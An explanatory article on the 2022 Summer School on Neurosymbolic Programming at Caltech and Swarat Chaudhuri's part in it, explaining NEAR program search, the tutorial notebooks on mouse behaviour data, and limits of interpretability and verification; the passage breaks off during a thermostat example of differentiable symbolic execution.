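# Swarat Chaudhuri and the Neurosymbolic Programming Summer School

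## What was the 2022 summer school, and what part did Chaudhuri play?

The first Summer School on Neurosymbolic Programming was a three-day course for students and researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in Pasadena, from 11 to 13 July 2022. It covered a way of building machine learning models that are partly neural network and partly readable computer code. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the school through "Understanding the World Through Code", a research project led by Armando Solar-Lezama of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Swarat Chaudhuri, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, co-organised the school, by his own account. He also taught the tutorial on the field's central methods with Yisong Yue and Jennifer Sun of Caltech.

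### Programs that are part code, part network

The field builds on program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from examples or from a specification of what the program must do. In Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill, for example, a user fills in a few cells by hand, and the software works out a small program that fills in the rest. In an interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances, the industry programme of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Solar-Lezama said that synthesis works best where a short program can already do something useful. Whether a short program is enough depends on the language, so researchers usually search for programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of task.

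A neurosymbolic program is a program learned from data that combines ordinary code with neural network modules. Suppose a neuroscientist films two mice and wants software to mark every video frame in which one mouse sniffs the other. Tracking software already supplies the animals' positions and speeds. An invented rule, in a DSL for this job, might read:

```
if   distance_to_other_mouse < 3 cm
and  speed < 5 cm/s
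and  facing(body_points) > 0.5
then "sniffing"
else "other"
```

The first two tests are ordinary code. The third uses a neural module called `facing`, a small neural network that takes the coordinates of the nose, ears and tail and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is high when the posture resembles that of a mouse turned towards its neighbour. For a mouse 2 cm away, moving at 1 cm/s, with a network output of 0.8, all three tests hold and the label is "sniffing". A mouse that runs past at 20 cm/s gets the label "other", and anyone who reads the rule can see that it failed the speed test. The 0.8 is harder to explain because it comes from the network's weights.

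An algorithm that learns such a rule has to find both the program's architecture, α, and its numerical parameters, θ. The architecture is which tests the program contains and how they fit together. The parameters here are the three thresholds and the weights of the network. The loss, L(α, θ), is a number that measures how badly the program's labels match those of a human expert. The algorithm looks for the α and θ that minimize the loss while obeying any hard constraint the user has set (for instance, that mice half a metre apart never count as sniffing). Standard neural network training can adjust θ in small steps, but it has no direct way to adjust α, since a program either contains a given test or lacks it. The number of possible architectures also grows very quickly with the length of the program.

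### The survey that set the terms

This account of the problem follows *Neurosymbolic Programming* (2021), a survey that Chaudhuri announced on X in December 2021, seven months before the school. The survey gave the field its working definitions. Chaudhuri wrote it with Ellis, Oleksandr Polozov, Rishabh Singh, Solar-Lezama and Yue, and three of the six taught at Caltech the following summer.

The survey's definitions depend on what people know about a component before training. A symbolic component is a function with a readable implementation, or at least a partial written specification of what it does. A neural component is a differentiable black box with many parameters and no such specification. The definitions also depend on how components are connected. In ordinary programming, two components can be connected only if certain requirements hold between them. For example, a function that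 expects a speed must receive a speed. The layers of a neural network have no such requirements between them. A neurosymbolic program contains neural components and either symbolic components or connections that impose requirements like those in ordinary programming. A program made entirely of neural modules therefore qualifies if explicit rules govern how the modules connect.

Chaudhuri and colleagues defined the field broadly. They included methods that learn neurosymbolic programs and methods that use neural networks to find programs of pure code. They left out Neural Turing Machines, which are neural networks with a readable and writable memory like a classical computer's, partly because these models don't naturally divide into modules with understandable interfaces.

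The authors acknowledged in their survey that the idea was not new. In the early 1990s, some researchers compiled hand-written rules into a neural network and then refined the network on data, while others extracted rules from trained networks. The authors conceded that this work had limited practical impact. They argued for trying again because datasets were larger, computers were faster, program synthesis had progressed, and machine learning had spread into settings where people need to trust and understand a model.

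Its claims for the approach are carefully worded. Neurosymbolic models are "commonly" easier to interpret and verify than neural networks. Programs can "sometimes" represent long procedures that deep networks handle badly, and the restrictions of a DSL "can" allow learning from less data. The evidence is a set of examples from individual projects, several on the behaviour of laboratory animals. The qualifiers matter because training could, as in the mouse rule, shift most of the computation into `facing`, and the code around it would then explain very little.

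### Chaudhuri, Yue and the Expeditions project

Chaudhuri came to machine learning from the study of program correctness. He earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2007 with a thesis on software model checking, a set of techniques for automatically checking whether a program can ever break a stated rule. He taught at Pennsylvania State University and Rice University before moving to Austin in January 2020. He was an associate professor there at the time of the school and became a full professor in September 2023. In *Curriculum vitae*, Chaudhuri (2023) describes using machine learning on problems of programming and formal reasoning, and applying methods from programming languages to machine learning to make systems "transparent, and secure by construction". By 2026 he was also a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London, according to his profile on X.

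Yue's background is in machine learning. He finished his doctorate at Cornell University in 2011, joined Caltech in 2014 and has been a full professor since 2020. He was also a principal scientist at the self-driving car company Argo AI during 2022. Sun was his doctoral student at the time and now teaches at Cornell.

These people had worked together for years before the school. Chaudhuri's publication list has papers with Solar-Lezama from 2010 onwards, starting with "Smooth interpretation", and with Yue from 2019. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama also shared an NSF grant from 2012 to 2016, whose title, "Marrying Program Analysis and Numerical Search", hints at the later field. In 2020 Chaudhuri, Yue, Sun and three others published NEAR, a search method that uses neural networks to evaluate unfinished programs. Chaudhuri, Yue and Sun later taught it at the school.

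They came together in one project with money from Expeditions in Computing, an NSF programme that has run since 2008 and includes some of the largest grants its computing directorate makes. NSF's *Expeditions in Computing Awards* lists "Understanding the World Through Code" as one of three awards for 2020, with MIT as lead institution and Solar-Lezama as lead principal investigator. Chaudhuri lists twelve members, including himself, at six universities. Six were at MIT, among them the biologist Philip Sharp, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of genes. Besides Chaudhuri, the others were Yue at Caltech, Isil Dillig at Austin, Chris Jermaine at Rice, Osbert Bastani at Pennsylvania and Noah Goodman at Stanford.

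The project's stated aim was scientific discovery. According to NSF's award abstract, machine learning already helps scientists sift large datasets but is less suited to devising hypotheses that fit the data or experiments to test them. The team proposed to learn models that resemble those scientists code by hand, so that a researcher could read a model, build existing knowledge into it and use it to plan an experiment. They planned to ground the work in real problems from organic chemistry, RNA splicing (the cutting and rejoining of genetic messages in the cell), cognitive and behavioural science, and computing systems. The award to MIT was $2,181,832, for April 2020 to March 2025. Chaudhuri puts the share under his supervision at $616,610.

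Solar-Lezama explained the project's title in the CSAIL interview. Scientists now often express their theories as code, in simulations that make precise predictions, so a system that can generate code to fit observations can, in principle, generate candidate theories. The mouse rule is a very modest theory of this kind, since it amounts to a hypothesis about what human experts mean by "sniffing".

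### Three days in Pasadena

Applications opened on 12 April 2022. Solar-Lezama (2022) announced the school in *Summer School on Neurosymbolic Programming July 11-13, Pasadena CA*, a post to a mailing list for researchers in programming languages and type theory. He described the school as part of the Expeditions project and invited students and researchers "from different backgrounds" who wanted to learn about the state of the art, the applications and the open problems through lectures and hands-on tutorials. Applicants had until 13 May, and graduate students had priority for limited travel funding. The contact for questions was Omar Costilla-Reyes, a research scientist in Solar-Lezama's group at MIT.

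The advertisement on that mailing list went to people who knew about programs and perhaps less about neural networks. On 25 April, Solar-Lezama spoke to a similar audience at a compiler seminar at the University of Illinois. His title, which NCSA gives as *Neurosymbolic programming, lessons from PL for better learning* (2022), presented programming languages (PL) research as a source of lessons for machine learning.

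No complete timetable has been found, but several sources together describe much of the programme. According to MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL researchers team up for neurosymbolic programming summer school*, Jacob Andreas of MIT gave the first keynote. Andreas studies how language can improve machine learning, and he discussed using it to guide program search and library learning, which means finding code fragments that recur in solved tasks and adding them to the DSL for reuse. In the mouse example, a phrase such as "slow and close" would lead a search algorithm to try speed and distance first. A recording listed in Class Central's *Natural Language Supervision for Deep Learning* is probably this keynote. The listing names no speaker, but its outline starts with a psychology experiment on how people learn and moves on to program synthesis.

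On the second day, Solar-Lezama described how program synthesis evolved into a tool for learning. Vikash Mansinghka, also of MIT, taught probabilistic programming on the second and third days, and Class Central's *Probabilistic Programming Tutorial* links to a recording of the first part. In probabilistic programming, the user writes a model as a program that makes random choices, and a general-purpose algorithm infers which choices probably produced the observed data. A neuroscientist could use it to estimate from noisy tracking data the probability that a mouse was sniffing, whereas the rule above gives only a yes or a no.

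David Choi of DeepMind presented AlphaCode, a system that writes programs for competitive programming problems. According to the description in Class Central's *Competitive Programming with AlphaCode*, large transformer models, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, generate many candidate programs. The system discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, then groups the rest into clusters and picks its submissions from them. Solar-Lezama later said in the CSAIL interview that AlphaCode had scored above the median human participant.

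AlphaCode did not fit easily with the rest of the programme, which may be why Choi closed with "takeaways for neurosymbolic programming". It writes ordinary code with no neural module inside, rather than programs in a small DSL for one kind of task. The survey's definition arguably still covers it, because the definition admits neural methods for finding pure code and AlphaCode combines a neural generator with a symbolic check (running the tests). But students also saw from AlphaCode that a large network trained on a great deal of existing code could achieve much without a hand-designed language.

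Katie Bouman of Caltech spoke about imaging black holes. According to Class Central's *Moving Beyond the First Portrait of Our Milky Way's Black Hole*, her talk covered the 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 and the 2022 image of the one in our own. Both required computational imaging, which reconstructs a picture from sparse and noisy measurements. An account of the school from the Chilean AI research centre Cenia wrongly credits neurosymbolic models with the first image. The talk was more loosely related to the school's subject. Bouman was looking for ways to exploit the underlying structure of the data, and she raised open problems on which neurosymbolic methods might help.

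Cenia also lists Charles Sutton of Google as a speaker but gives no topic for his talk. Sutton had worked with Chaudhuri on a 2018 paper about learning programs that reuse neural modules from one task to the next.

The Cenia article is the fullest account from anyone in the audience. Felipe del Río, a doctoral student at the centre, valued meeting people who worked on related topics and studying areas outside his own strengths. He also liked the pairing of talks by leading researchers with applied tutorials. His interest in the field was practical, because he said deep learning models work as black boxes, which makes them hard to use in areas such as healthcare, where someone has to explain the decisions. Del Río was the kind of student the call had aimed at, but he was speaking to his own institution's news page, and his account doesn't show how much the other participants learned.

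### Chaudhuri's part

No official list of organisers has been found, so the evidence on who ran the school is piecemeal. Chaudhuri lists "Co-organizer, Summer School on Neurosymbolic Programming, 2022" under professional service. Yue's CV lists the school under "Selected Other Service" without naming a role. MIT CSAIL reported that its researchers "helped organize" the event, and quoted Costilla-Reyes as saying that "our objective" was to build momentum for the research and present what it could do for science. Cenia described the school as an MIT initiative.

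These statements are compatible and suggest a shared effort centred at MIT. Solar-Lezama led the project that paid for the school and sent out the call, and a member of his group answered enquiries. Yue, as the project's only Caltech member, is the most likely link to the venue, though this is an inference. Chaudhuri's claim to have co-organised the school rests on his own CV. His place in the project and long collaboration with the others make the claim credible, but nothing in the record supports calling him the school's founder or head. His name does not appear in CSAIL's report or Cenia's, but CSAIL was writing about its own staff and Cenia about its own student, so the omission is weak evidence of how much he did.

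His teaching is better documented. Yue lists a tutorial on neurosymbolic programming in July 2022, "co-taught with Swarat Chaudhuri and Jennifer Sun". Class Central credits the three jointly with two recorded sessions, *Neurosymbolic Program Architecture Search* (43 minutes) and *Neurosymbolic Program Architecture Search Methods* (35 minutes), so the listings don't show which parts, if any, Chaudhuri taught alone. Chaudhuri also names a fourth teacher, his doctoral student Atharva Sehgal, who may have helped with the exercises or the preparation.

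He was well prepared for the job. He had taught a graduate course on program synthesis at Austin every spring since 2020, and he was first author of the survey that defined the field. That December, the machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted a shorter version of the Pasadena tutorial, which NeurIPS's *Neurosymbolic Programming* describes as an abridgement of the one at the summer school.

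## How did the school teach students to learn a program from data?

Chaudhuri, Yue and Sun combined their lectures with three programming exercises of about 30 minutes each. In the first exercise, students wrote the structure of a program by hand and the computer fitted the numbers in it. In the other two, the computer also chose the structure, using plain enumeration in the second and NEAR in the third. The exercises are Jupyter notebooks, which mix explanation with code that students can edit and run. They are on the website *Neurosymbolic Programming Tutorial (POPL23)*, which is named after a later conference version. Acknowledgements in the first and third notebooks credit Sun and Atharva Sehgal, so Sehgal helped write the exercises.

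### A program written by hand

According to the Neurosymbolic Programming Tutorial's *Notebook 1*, the exercises use a subset of the Caltech Mouse Social Interactions Dataset (CalMS21), which has expert labels for over three million video frames of a resident mouse and an intruder in the resident's cage. The school's version has 5,000 training clips of 13 frames each and covers one behaviour, "investigation". Each clip has one label, for its middle frame. Students had the positions of seven body points per mouse, along with 18 ready-made features based on ones that neuroscientists had designed, such as speed and the distance from the resident's nose to the intruder.

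Megan Tjandrasuwita of MIT had developed the DSL for earlier research on how experts differ in their labelling. It has eight selectors, each of which picks out one kind of feature and turns it into a score with a few adjustable weights. `Or` adds two scores, `And` multiplies them, and a window function averages over neighbouring frames. The notebook's sample program is:

```
Window5Avg( Or(AccelerationSelect, OverlapBboxesSelect) )
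```

This program uses the animals' acceleration and the overlap between the boxes drawn around them, averaged over five frames. It has ten adjustable numbers, compared with 690 in the small neural network in the same notebook. Students compared the two by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged clips that show investigation) with recall (the share of investigation clips that the model flags). The network scored 0.73 and the sample program 0.30, out of a possible 1.

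Students then looked for better combinations of features. In the Neurosymbolic Programming Tutorial's *Notebook 3*, a program that replaces box overlap with nose distance and averages over all 13 frames scores 0.60. Changing the architecture doubled the score of a very small program, so it makes sense to automate the choice of architecture.

### Why gradient descent is not enough

The tutorial's version of the learning problem matches the one that Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, set for NEAR. The algorithm looks for the architecture α and parameters θ that minimise a sum:

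```
s(α) + ζ(α, θ)
```

Here ζ is the prediction error, and s is the structural cost. Each rule in the DSL's grammar has a fixed cost of zero or more, and s(α) is the total cost of the rules used to build the program. A longer program is therefore preferred only if it reduces the prediction error enough to offset its added structural cost. The user can multiply s by a weight. When Shah and colleagues raised this weight from 1 to 8 on a mouse-sniffing task, the depth of the learned program fell from 8 to 2, and its F1 score fell from 0.46 to 0.22.

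Gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, calculates how a small change to each number in θ would affect the error, then adjusts all the numbers to reduce the error. It can't choose α this way, because no program lies halfway between `Or` and `And`. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this structural discontinuity.

A similar problem can arise within a fixed architecture, because the output of "if a > 0 then b else c" can jump when a crosses zero. NEAR replaces the jump with a blend, σ(βa)·b + (1 − σ(βa))·c, where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the output switches between b and c. Researchers have tried the same approach on the architecture, giving each option a weight and training the weights. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, this works well on simple problems. On harder ones, gradient descent tends to get stuck at a poor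 solution, because a program has far fewer parameters than a neural network and so fewer ways to escape. The tutorial therefore used gradient descent for θ and a separate search for α.

### Enumeration

The simplest search starts from an empty program and fills it in by following the grammar. These steps, with shortened names, lead to a program that one of the notebook's searches found:

```
?clip
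Or(?clip, ?clip)
Or(Filter(?frame), Filter(?frame))
Or(Filter(?frame), Filter(acceleration))
Or(Filter(overlap), Filter(acceleration))
```

Each question mark is a hole, and the word after it gives the type of input that the missing piece must accept. A `?clip` hole needs a piece that scores a whole clip, while a `?frame` hole needs one that scores a single frame. `Filter` combines the frame scores into a score for the clip. The third line applies the `Filter` rule twice. The types save work because the algorithm never puts `acceleration`, which reads single frames, directly into a `?clip` hole.

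Even so, the number of candidates grows rapidly with depth. A saved log in the Neurosymbolic Programming Tutorial records eight complete programs at depth 2 and 648 at depth 5. Of the 648, eight use one feature each, 128 join two features with `Or` or `And` (2 × 8 × 8), and 512 put three features into an if-then-else (8 × 8 × 8). Joining two of those conditionals with `Or` would add another 262,144 programs.

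Enumeration also requires fitting each program before evaluating it. In the log, fitting 25 programs took 161 seconds, so fitting all 648 would have taken more than an hour at that rate. A useful shortcut would reject whole families of programs without fitting their members.

### How NEAR judges an unfinished program

NEAR (Neural Admissible Relaxation) estimates how good an unfinished program could become. Class Central's chapter list for the session 2 recording places this idea right after enumeration. The site's summary names RobustFill as the session's second method, but the chapter list doesn't mention it.

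The method treats the choice of architecture as a shortest-path problem on a graph. Each node is a program, partial or complete, and each edge applies a grammar rule that makes the program slightly more complete. An edge's length is the structural cost of its rule, and the last edge on a path, which reaches a complete program, also includes that program's prediction error. The shortest path from the empty program to a complete one therefore leads to the best program. The search is difficult because the error, usually the larger part of the cost, is added only at the last edge.

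NEAR estimates the error early by filling every hole in the partial program with a neural network. Each network must accept and return the right types, so a hole that takes a sequence gets a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step. Gradient descent then trains the networks together with any parameters already in the partial program. The error that remains after training is the heuristic, h. The partial program's score is f = g + h, where g is the structural cost so far.

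NEAR works with standard search algorithms. A* always expands the partial program with the lowest f and stops when the item with the lowest f is a complete program. Branch-and-bound search follows promising branches to the end, then discards every partial program whose f is higher than that of the best complete program so far.

In an example with invented numbers, partial program A has a structural cost of 0.02 and an error of 0.10 with networks in its holes, so its f is 0.12. Partial program B has a structural cost of 0.01 and an error of 0.30, so its f is 0.31. The search expands A first and reaches a complete program with a cost of 0.15. If h never overestimates, every completion of B has a cost of at least 0.31, so the search can drop B.

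This reasoning depends on h being an admissible heuristic, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost, J. J is the lowest sum of added structural cost and final error over all ways of completing the program. Suppose the networks can represent anything a completion could compute, and training finds their best weights. The best completion then corresponds to one possible setting of the networks. Training picks the setting with the lowest error, so its error h can't be higher than that completion's error. J is that completion's error plus its added structural cost, which is never negative, so h ≤ J.

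Students could check the premise on the mouse data. The hand-written program, which used nose distance and acceleration as features, had an F1 score of 0.60. Replacing the two features with small networks while keeping the program's structure raised the score to 0.71, and replacing the whole program with a single recurrent network raised it to 0.76. The score rose each time networks replaced more of the program, which is consistent with the premise.

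### What happens when the networks fall short

Real networks are finite, and training rarely finds the best weights. Shah and colleagues therefore proved a weaker statement, h ≤ J + ε, where ε is the largest overestimate. Under this condition, both search algorithms return a program whose cost is within ε of the best possible. In the invented example, B's completions would have a cost of at least 0.31 − ε, so dropping B is safe as long as ε is below 0.16. The proof doesn't establish how large ε is on a given problem.

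Larger networks are only a partial remedy, because a network that fits the data perfectly from any starting point gives h = 0 everywhere. That heuristic is admissible, but with it A* does no better than breadth-first search. Shah and colleagues had to look for network sizes between the two extremes. To save time, they also limited how many partial programs the search kept (eight in the mouse experiments) and how many ways it could extend each one. They acknowledged that, with these limits, the search is no longer guaranteed to find the best program.

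The notebook logs show that practice can be far from the theory. In one A* run, the second, third and fourth lines of the listing above had f scores of 0.75, 0.64 and 0.59, while the complete program on the last line had a score of 0.32. An admissible heuristic would have kept all three f scores at or below 0.32, so ε was at least 0.43 in this run. The networks trained for four passes over the data and the complete programs for twelve, which probably explains part of the gap.

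The same run discarded the partial program `Filter(?frame)`, with an f of 0.82. A separate depth-first search completed it with a single feature, nose distance, at a cost of 0.25, so the discarded branch contained a simpler program with a lower cost. The difference on the test clips was small (F1 scores of 0.66 and 0.63), but the guarantee had not prevented the mistake. In practice, NEAR is a good rule of thumb with a theoretical justification, and its value has to be judged by experiment.

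### How well NEAR worked

Shah and colleagues tested NEAR on three collections of movement data. The two tasks on CRIM13, a different mouse dataset from the one used at the school, were to recognise sniffing and to recognise frames with no behaviour of interest ("other"). The Fly-vs.-Fly data contain seven kinds of action between pairs of fruit flies. The third collection tracks professional basketball players, and the task was to identify who had the ball. The training sets ranged from 5,339 to 18,000 recorded movements.

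The experiments compared NEAR with four other ways of choosing an architecture: enumeration, random sampling, Monte Carlo tree search (which samples more often where earlier samples did well) and a genetic algorithm (which mutates and recombines programs). A small recurrent network served as a purely neural baseline. The table gives average F1 scores over three runs.

| Task | Best of the four other searches | A* with NEAR | Branch-and-bound with NEAR | Recurrent network |
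|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, sniffing | 0.338 (tree search) | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.481 |
| Mice, "other" | 0.768 (genetic) | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.785 |
| Fruit flies | 0.868 (genetic) | 0.885 | 0.892 | 0.964 |
| Basketball | 0.857 (enumeration) | 0.918 | 0.903 | 0.950 |

The gain is clearest in basketball. On "other", NEAR only tied with the genetic algorithm. On sniffing, A* with NEAR beat tree search by 0.031, but this lead means little because its scores had a standard deviation of 0.114 across the three runs. The paper's statement that NEAR's programs lose at most 10% of the network's F1 score holds for branch-and-bound, but A* lost 23% on sniffing.

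Results by accuracy, the share of correct labels, are similar except on sniffing. The better NEAR variant reached 0.906 in basketball against 0.844 for the best other search, 0.876 against 0.850 on the flies, and 0.729 against 0.727 on "other". On sniffing, enumeration had the higher accuracy (0.851 against 0.829) but an F1 score of only 0.221. Accuracy can mislead here because a program can label most frames correctly while missing much of the behaviour, so all the searches selected programs by F1 score.

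To compare search times, the paper plots the best cost found so far against running time. NEAR often found a lower-cost program than the other methods, or an equally good one much sooner, although the others had at least as long to run. These results are from 2020, and the one-layer network used for comparison was modest even then. The 2021 survey by Chaudhuri and colleagues already described a successor, dPads, which turns the whole choice of architecture into one continuous optimisation problem. The course still used NEAR, as do the later notebooks for *The neurosym Library*.

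Students could compare NEAR with enumeration on a rarer behaviour, mounting. In the saved logs, NEAR took 64 seconds and reached an F1 score of 0.33, while enumeration took 161 seconds for its 25 programs and reached 0.14. The comparison shows an advantage for NEAR only in speed, because the gap in F1 score came from chance differences in training. Enumeration had also trained NEAR's winning program, which uses the ratio of each mouse's length to its width. That program did slightly worse in the enumeration run, so the algorithm chose another one, which did badly on the test clips.

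### Learning from solved problems

NEAR starts from scratch on each dataset and trains new networks for each partial program. Session 3 covered a different approach, in which a network learns from many solved problems how to write programs for new ones. The chapter list on Class Central starts with greedy search and beam search, then compares learned search with neural relaxations such as NEAR. It ends with library learning, safe learning and symbolic execution.

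A network of this kind gives a probability for each possible next piece of the program. Greedy search always takes the most probable piece, so it can miss the most probable program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives `Or` a probability of 0.6 and `And` 0.4, but that the best continuation has a probability of 0.5 after `Or` and 0.9 after `And`. Greedy search returns a program with probability 0.30 instead of the one with probability 0.36. Beam search keeps several partial programs at each step, and would find the more probable program here if it kept two.

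RobustFill, the example in Class Central's summary, applies this approach to the spreadsheet tasks that Flash Fill handles. Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) had only a few hundred real tasks, too few for training, so they generated random programs in a DSL for editing text, made up suitable inputs, and ran the programs to get the outputs. The network learned to infer the program from the inputs and outputs. For each of 205 real tasks, it was given four examples and had to get six more exactly right. It succeeded on 92% of the tasks, against 34% for the best earlier neural system. When the examples contained typing errors, it still succeeded on 80%, while a hand-engineered system fell to 6%.

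RobustFill can run a candidate program on the given examples and reject it if it fails, but a program that passes four examples may still be wrong. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) says more generally that purely neural synthesis does not guarantee correct programs. The approach also needs a supply of solved problems. Random programs were good enough for text editing, where the network mainly had to learn what each operation does. Shah and colleagues had no such collection for animal behaviour, which is one reason NEAR learns from the task's own data alone.

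Library learning changes the language as well as the search. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that alternates between solving problems and two kinds of "sleep". In one, it adds recurring code to the DSL. In the other, it trains a network to guide future searches, partly on programs it has made up from the current library. The paper applies the system to eight kinds of problem. In an example that Chaudhuri and colleagues discuss, it started with basic list operations and about 100 practice problems, and built a library in which a short program can sort a list. The same program would be too long to find if it were written in the original operations. The practice problems have to range from easy to hard because the system can only extract building blocks from problems it has already solved.

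## Can the learned programs be interpreted and verified?

Chaudhuri and his co-authors usually qualify their claim that neurosymbolic programs are easier to understand and check than neural networks. The 2021 survey uses "commonly", and the abstract of a talk Chaudhuri gave in February 2023 uses "in many cases". The abstract for the NeurIPS tutorial by Chaudhuri and colleagues states without qualification that the programs "are easier to analyze and verify". The argument in the survey supports only the qualified claim. Chaudhuri and colleagues reason there that these programs resemble human-written code because they consist of modules and symbolic building blocks, and that the benefit is greatest when the learning algorithm favours simple programs with more code in them.

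### What a scientist can read off a program

The standard example is a program that NEAR learned for recognising when one mouse sniffs another. With the DSL's notation spelled out, it scores each video frame like this:

```
if   0.0217 × distance − 0.2785 > 0
then 3.7426 + weighted sum of four acceleration measurements
else 1.822 − 0.2143 × distance
```

The program has nine learned numbers and no neural module. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) reports that its accuracy is 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent network, but accuracy is a lenient measure for this task.

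In the survey's explanation of the program, mice that are close together are sniffing, and mice further apart are sniffing if their accelerations differ little. *Neurosymbolic Programming for Science* (Sun, Tjandrasuwita et al., 2022) explains what appears to be the same program differently, saying that mice further apart are sniffing if the accelerations themselves are small. Two distant mice that speed up together would fit the first explanation but not the second. Neither explanation follows exactly from the program's weights, two of which raise the score as acceleration grows. Chaudhuri, Yue and Solar-Lezama co-wrote both papers, so even experts on these programs can explain a three-line one inconsistently.

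Readers can settle such questions from the code. The test switches branches at a distance of about 12.8 in the dataset's units. Beyond that distance, two motionless mice score 3.74, while two mice at distance zero score 1.82. If a higher score means that sniffing is more likely, the rule scores a motionless pair on opposite sides of the cage as more likely to be sniffing than a pair nose to nose. A biologist who knows nothing about neural networks could notice this and check the video to see whether it matters.

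Sun and colleagues place such programs on a scale from an ordinary neural network to a program written by hand. Their hand-written example, which has no learned numbers, labels a fly as attacking if its speed exceeds 2 and its heading is within 0.1 of the direction to its target. The formula for the direction, atan(Δy/Δx), is wrong because it gives the same angle for a target straight ahead and one straight behind, so a fly running directly away from its target can count as attacking. The example is only a sketch, but a reader can find the error and fix it in one line, which nobody can do with the weights of a network.

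The neurosymbolic encoder falls between the two ends of the scale. It summarises a stretch of movement as a list of numbers. A program computes some of them and a network computes the rest, and a scientist can trace only the program's numbers back through the code. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes the same boundary. An explanation taken from the symbolic part is faithful to that part's computation, but it doesn't explain how the neural part produced the symbols.

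Sun and colleagues also expect readable programs to handle changed conditions better. When a laboratory changes the size of the test area, the relative size of the mice changes too, and a classifier trained in the old area makes errors. A scientist could correct for this by rescaling a readable program. This is plausible for a program like the one above, but they report no experiment that tests it.

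### Readable to whom?

The survey's other main example is a learned program that controls a race car's accelerator using two of the 29 available sensors. The program sets a higher target engine speed when the car is close to the centre line of the track than when it is further away. The rest is a PID controller, a standard formula for bringing a quantity to a target value. This formula would be immediately familiar to a control engineer but perhaps not to a neuroscientist.

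Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own field, experts on animal behaviour may struggle with generic programming constructs such as `map` and `fold`, which process a sequence item by item. Megan Tjandrasuwita and her co-authors therefore replaced these constructs with a filter over time, which a biologist can interpret as a human annotator's response to a feature over successive frames.

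Schmid and De Raedt concluded more generally that interpretability depends strongly on who receives an explanation, what it contains, why the person needs it and what form it takes. Their report, *Approaches and Applications of Inductive Programming*, covers a 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. At that seminar, Lun Ai of Imperial College London challenged the assumption that people understand logic programs, which consist of explicit rules. Ai and his co-authors had found that learned rules measurably improved people's understanding of simple classification tasks. In a later study, on learning a game, explanations were helpful in some cases and harmful in others. These programs contained no neural modules, so the result suggests that readable code is not enough for understanding.

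Comparable evidence for neurosymbolic programs is scarce. Sun and colleagues list properties that researchers could measure, such as whether an explanation is compact, whether it stays similar for similar inputs, and whether the user can act on it. They call measuring these properties in scientific settings an open problem, partly because it requires expensive experts' time. The claim that the programs are easier to interpret therefore rests mostly on examples that their developers chose.

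### When a readable program is the wrong one

Even a program that the user fully understands may be the wrong one. In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, whose five authors include Osbert Bastani and Isil Dillig of the Expeditions project, a user wants to crop photographs to the people holding baseball bats. The right program looks for a person next to a bat. The user demonstrates the task on a photograph of three people with bats, but the neural object detector misses the middle bat. The right program therefore returns two crops instead of the user's three, so the synthesizer rejects it and may choose another program that happens to match the demonstration.

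The proposed remedy is to track the network's uncertainty. Conformal prediction replaces each guess with a set of labels that contains the true one with high probability. Suppose the task is to count the handwritten digits greater than 5, and the network's sets for four digits are {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The right program can return 2 or 3, so it remains a candidate if the user's answer is 2. A firm guess of 8 for the second digit would have made the count 3 and eliminated the program.

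Many wrong programs also remain, so the system asks the user for more information, either another worked example or the label of a single image. It picks the question whose least helpful answer would eliminate the most programs. If the user says that the second digit is a 0, for example, a rival program that counts just 7s and 8s can return only 1, and the system drops it. The questions stop when all the remaining programs behave alike. This system, SmartLabel, found the intended program in 98% of 112 tasks, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions, while earlier techniques managed at most 65%. The gain depends on the user answering correctly and on the label sets containing the true label.

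### Verification with the network left out

Verification means proving that a program has a given property for every input in a set. The usual methods work well on programs that are small or that can be split into parts and proved separately. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that neural networks are neither small nor easy to split this way, and in 2021 they called the verification of state-of-the-art networks for complex tasks "a faraway goal". In 2025, Chaudhuri wrote that verification had "only scaled to fairly small models".

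The code around a network sometimes lets a verifier check the program without analyzing the network. The verifier treats the network's output as arbitrary and tries to prove that the program is safe for every possible output. One design that makes this possible adds a monitor and a shield. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the network's proposal could lead to an unsafe state. If it could, the shield, a simple controller that the verifier has proved safe, acts instead. The network can be any size because the proof doesn't depend on its internals.

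This approach fails when safety depends on the values that the network produces. If a network sets a room's heating power and the verifier allows for any power, the verifier cannot rule out overheating. A model verified only after training may also fail to satisfy a property that was never part of its training objective. In a conference talk, *Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, Chaudhuri (2023) gave this as his reason for combining the two steps. According to the survey, a failed proof also gives the developer no obvious next step. DSE, the last method on Class Central's chapter list for the tutorial, combines training and verification.

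### Running a thermostat on sets of temperatures

DSE stands for Differentiable Symbolic Execution. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, published the method four months before the school. One of their test programs is a thermostat with two neural modules:

```
repeat 20 times:
    if isOn <= 0.5:
        isOn = cool_net(x)
        x = cooling(x)
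    else:
        isOn, heat = heat_net(x)
        x = warming(x, heat)
```

The room temperature x starts between 60 and 64 degrees with the heater off, and it must stay between 55 and 83. An ordinary test runs the program from one starting temperature, say 61.5. Symbolic execution runs the program on the whole range at once and follows every branch that some value in the range could take.

As an example of one step, with invented numbers, suppose x is between 60 and 64 and isOn is between 0.2 and 0.6. Both branches are possible. Cooling lowers the temperature by 2 degrees, so the first path ends between 58 and 62, which is safe. On the second path, the network's heat setting adds between 10 and 22 degrees, so the temperature ends between 70 and 86. The top of this range is too hot, so the verifier can't prove the program safe.

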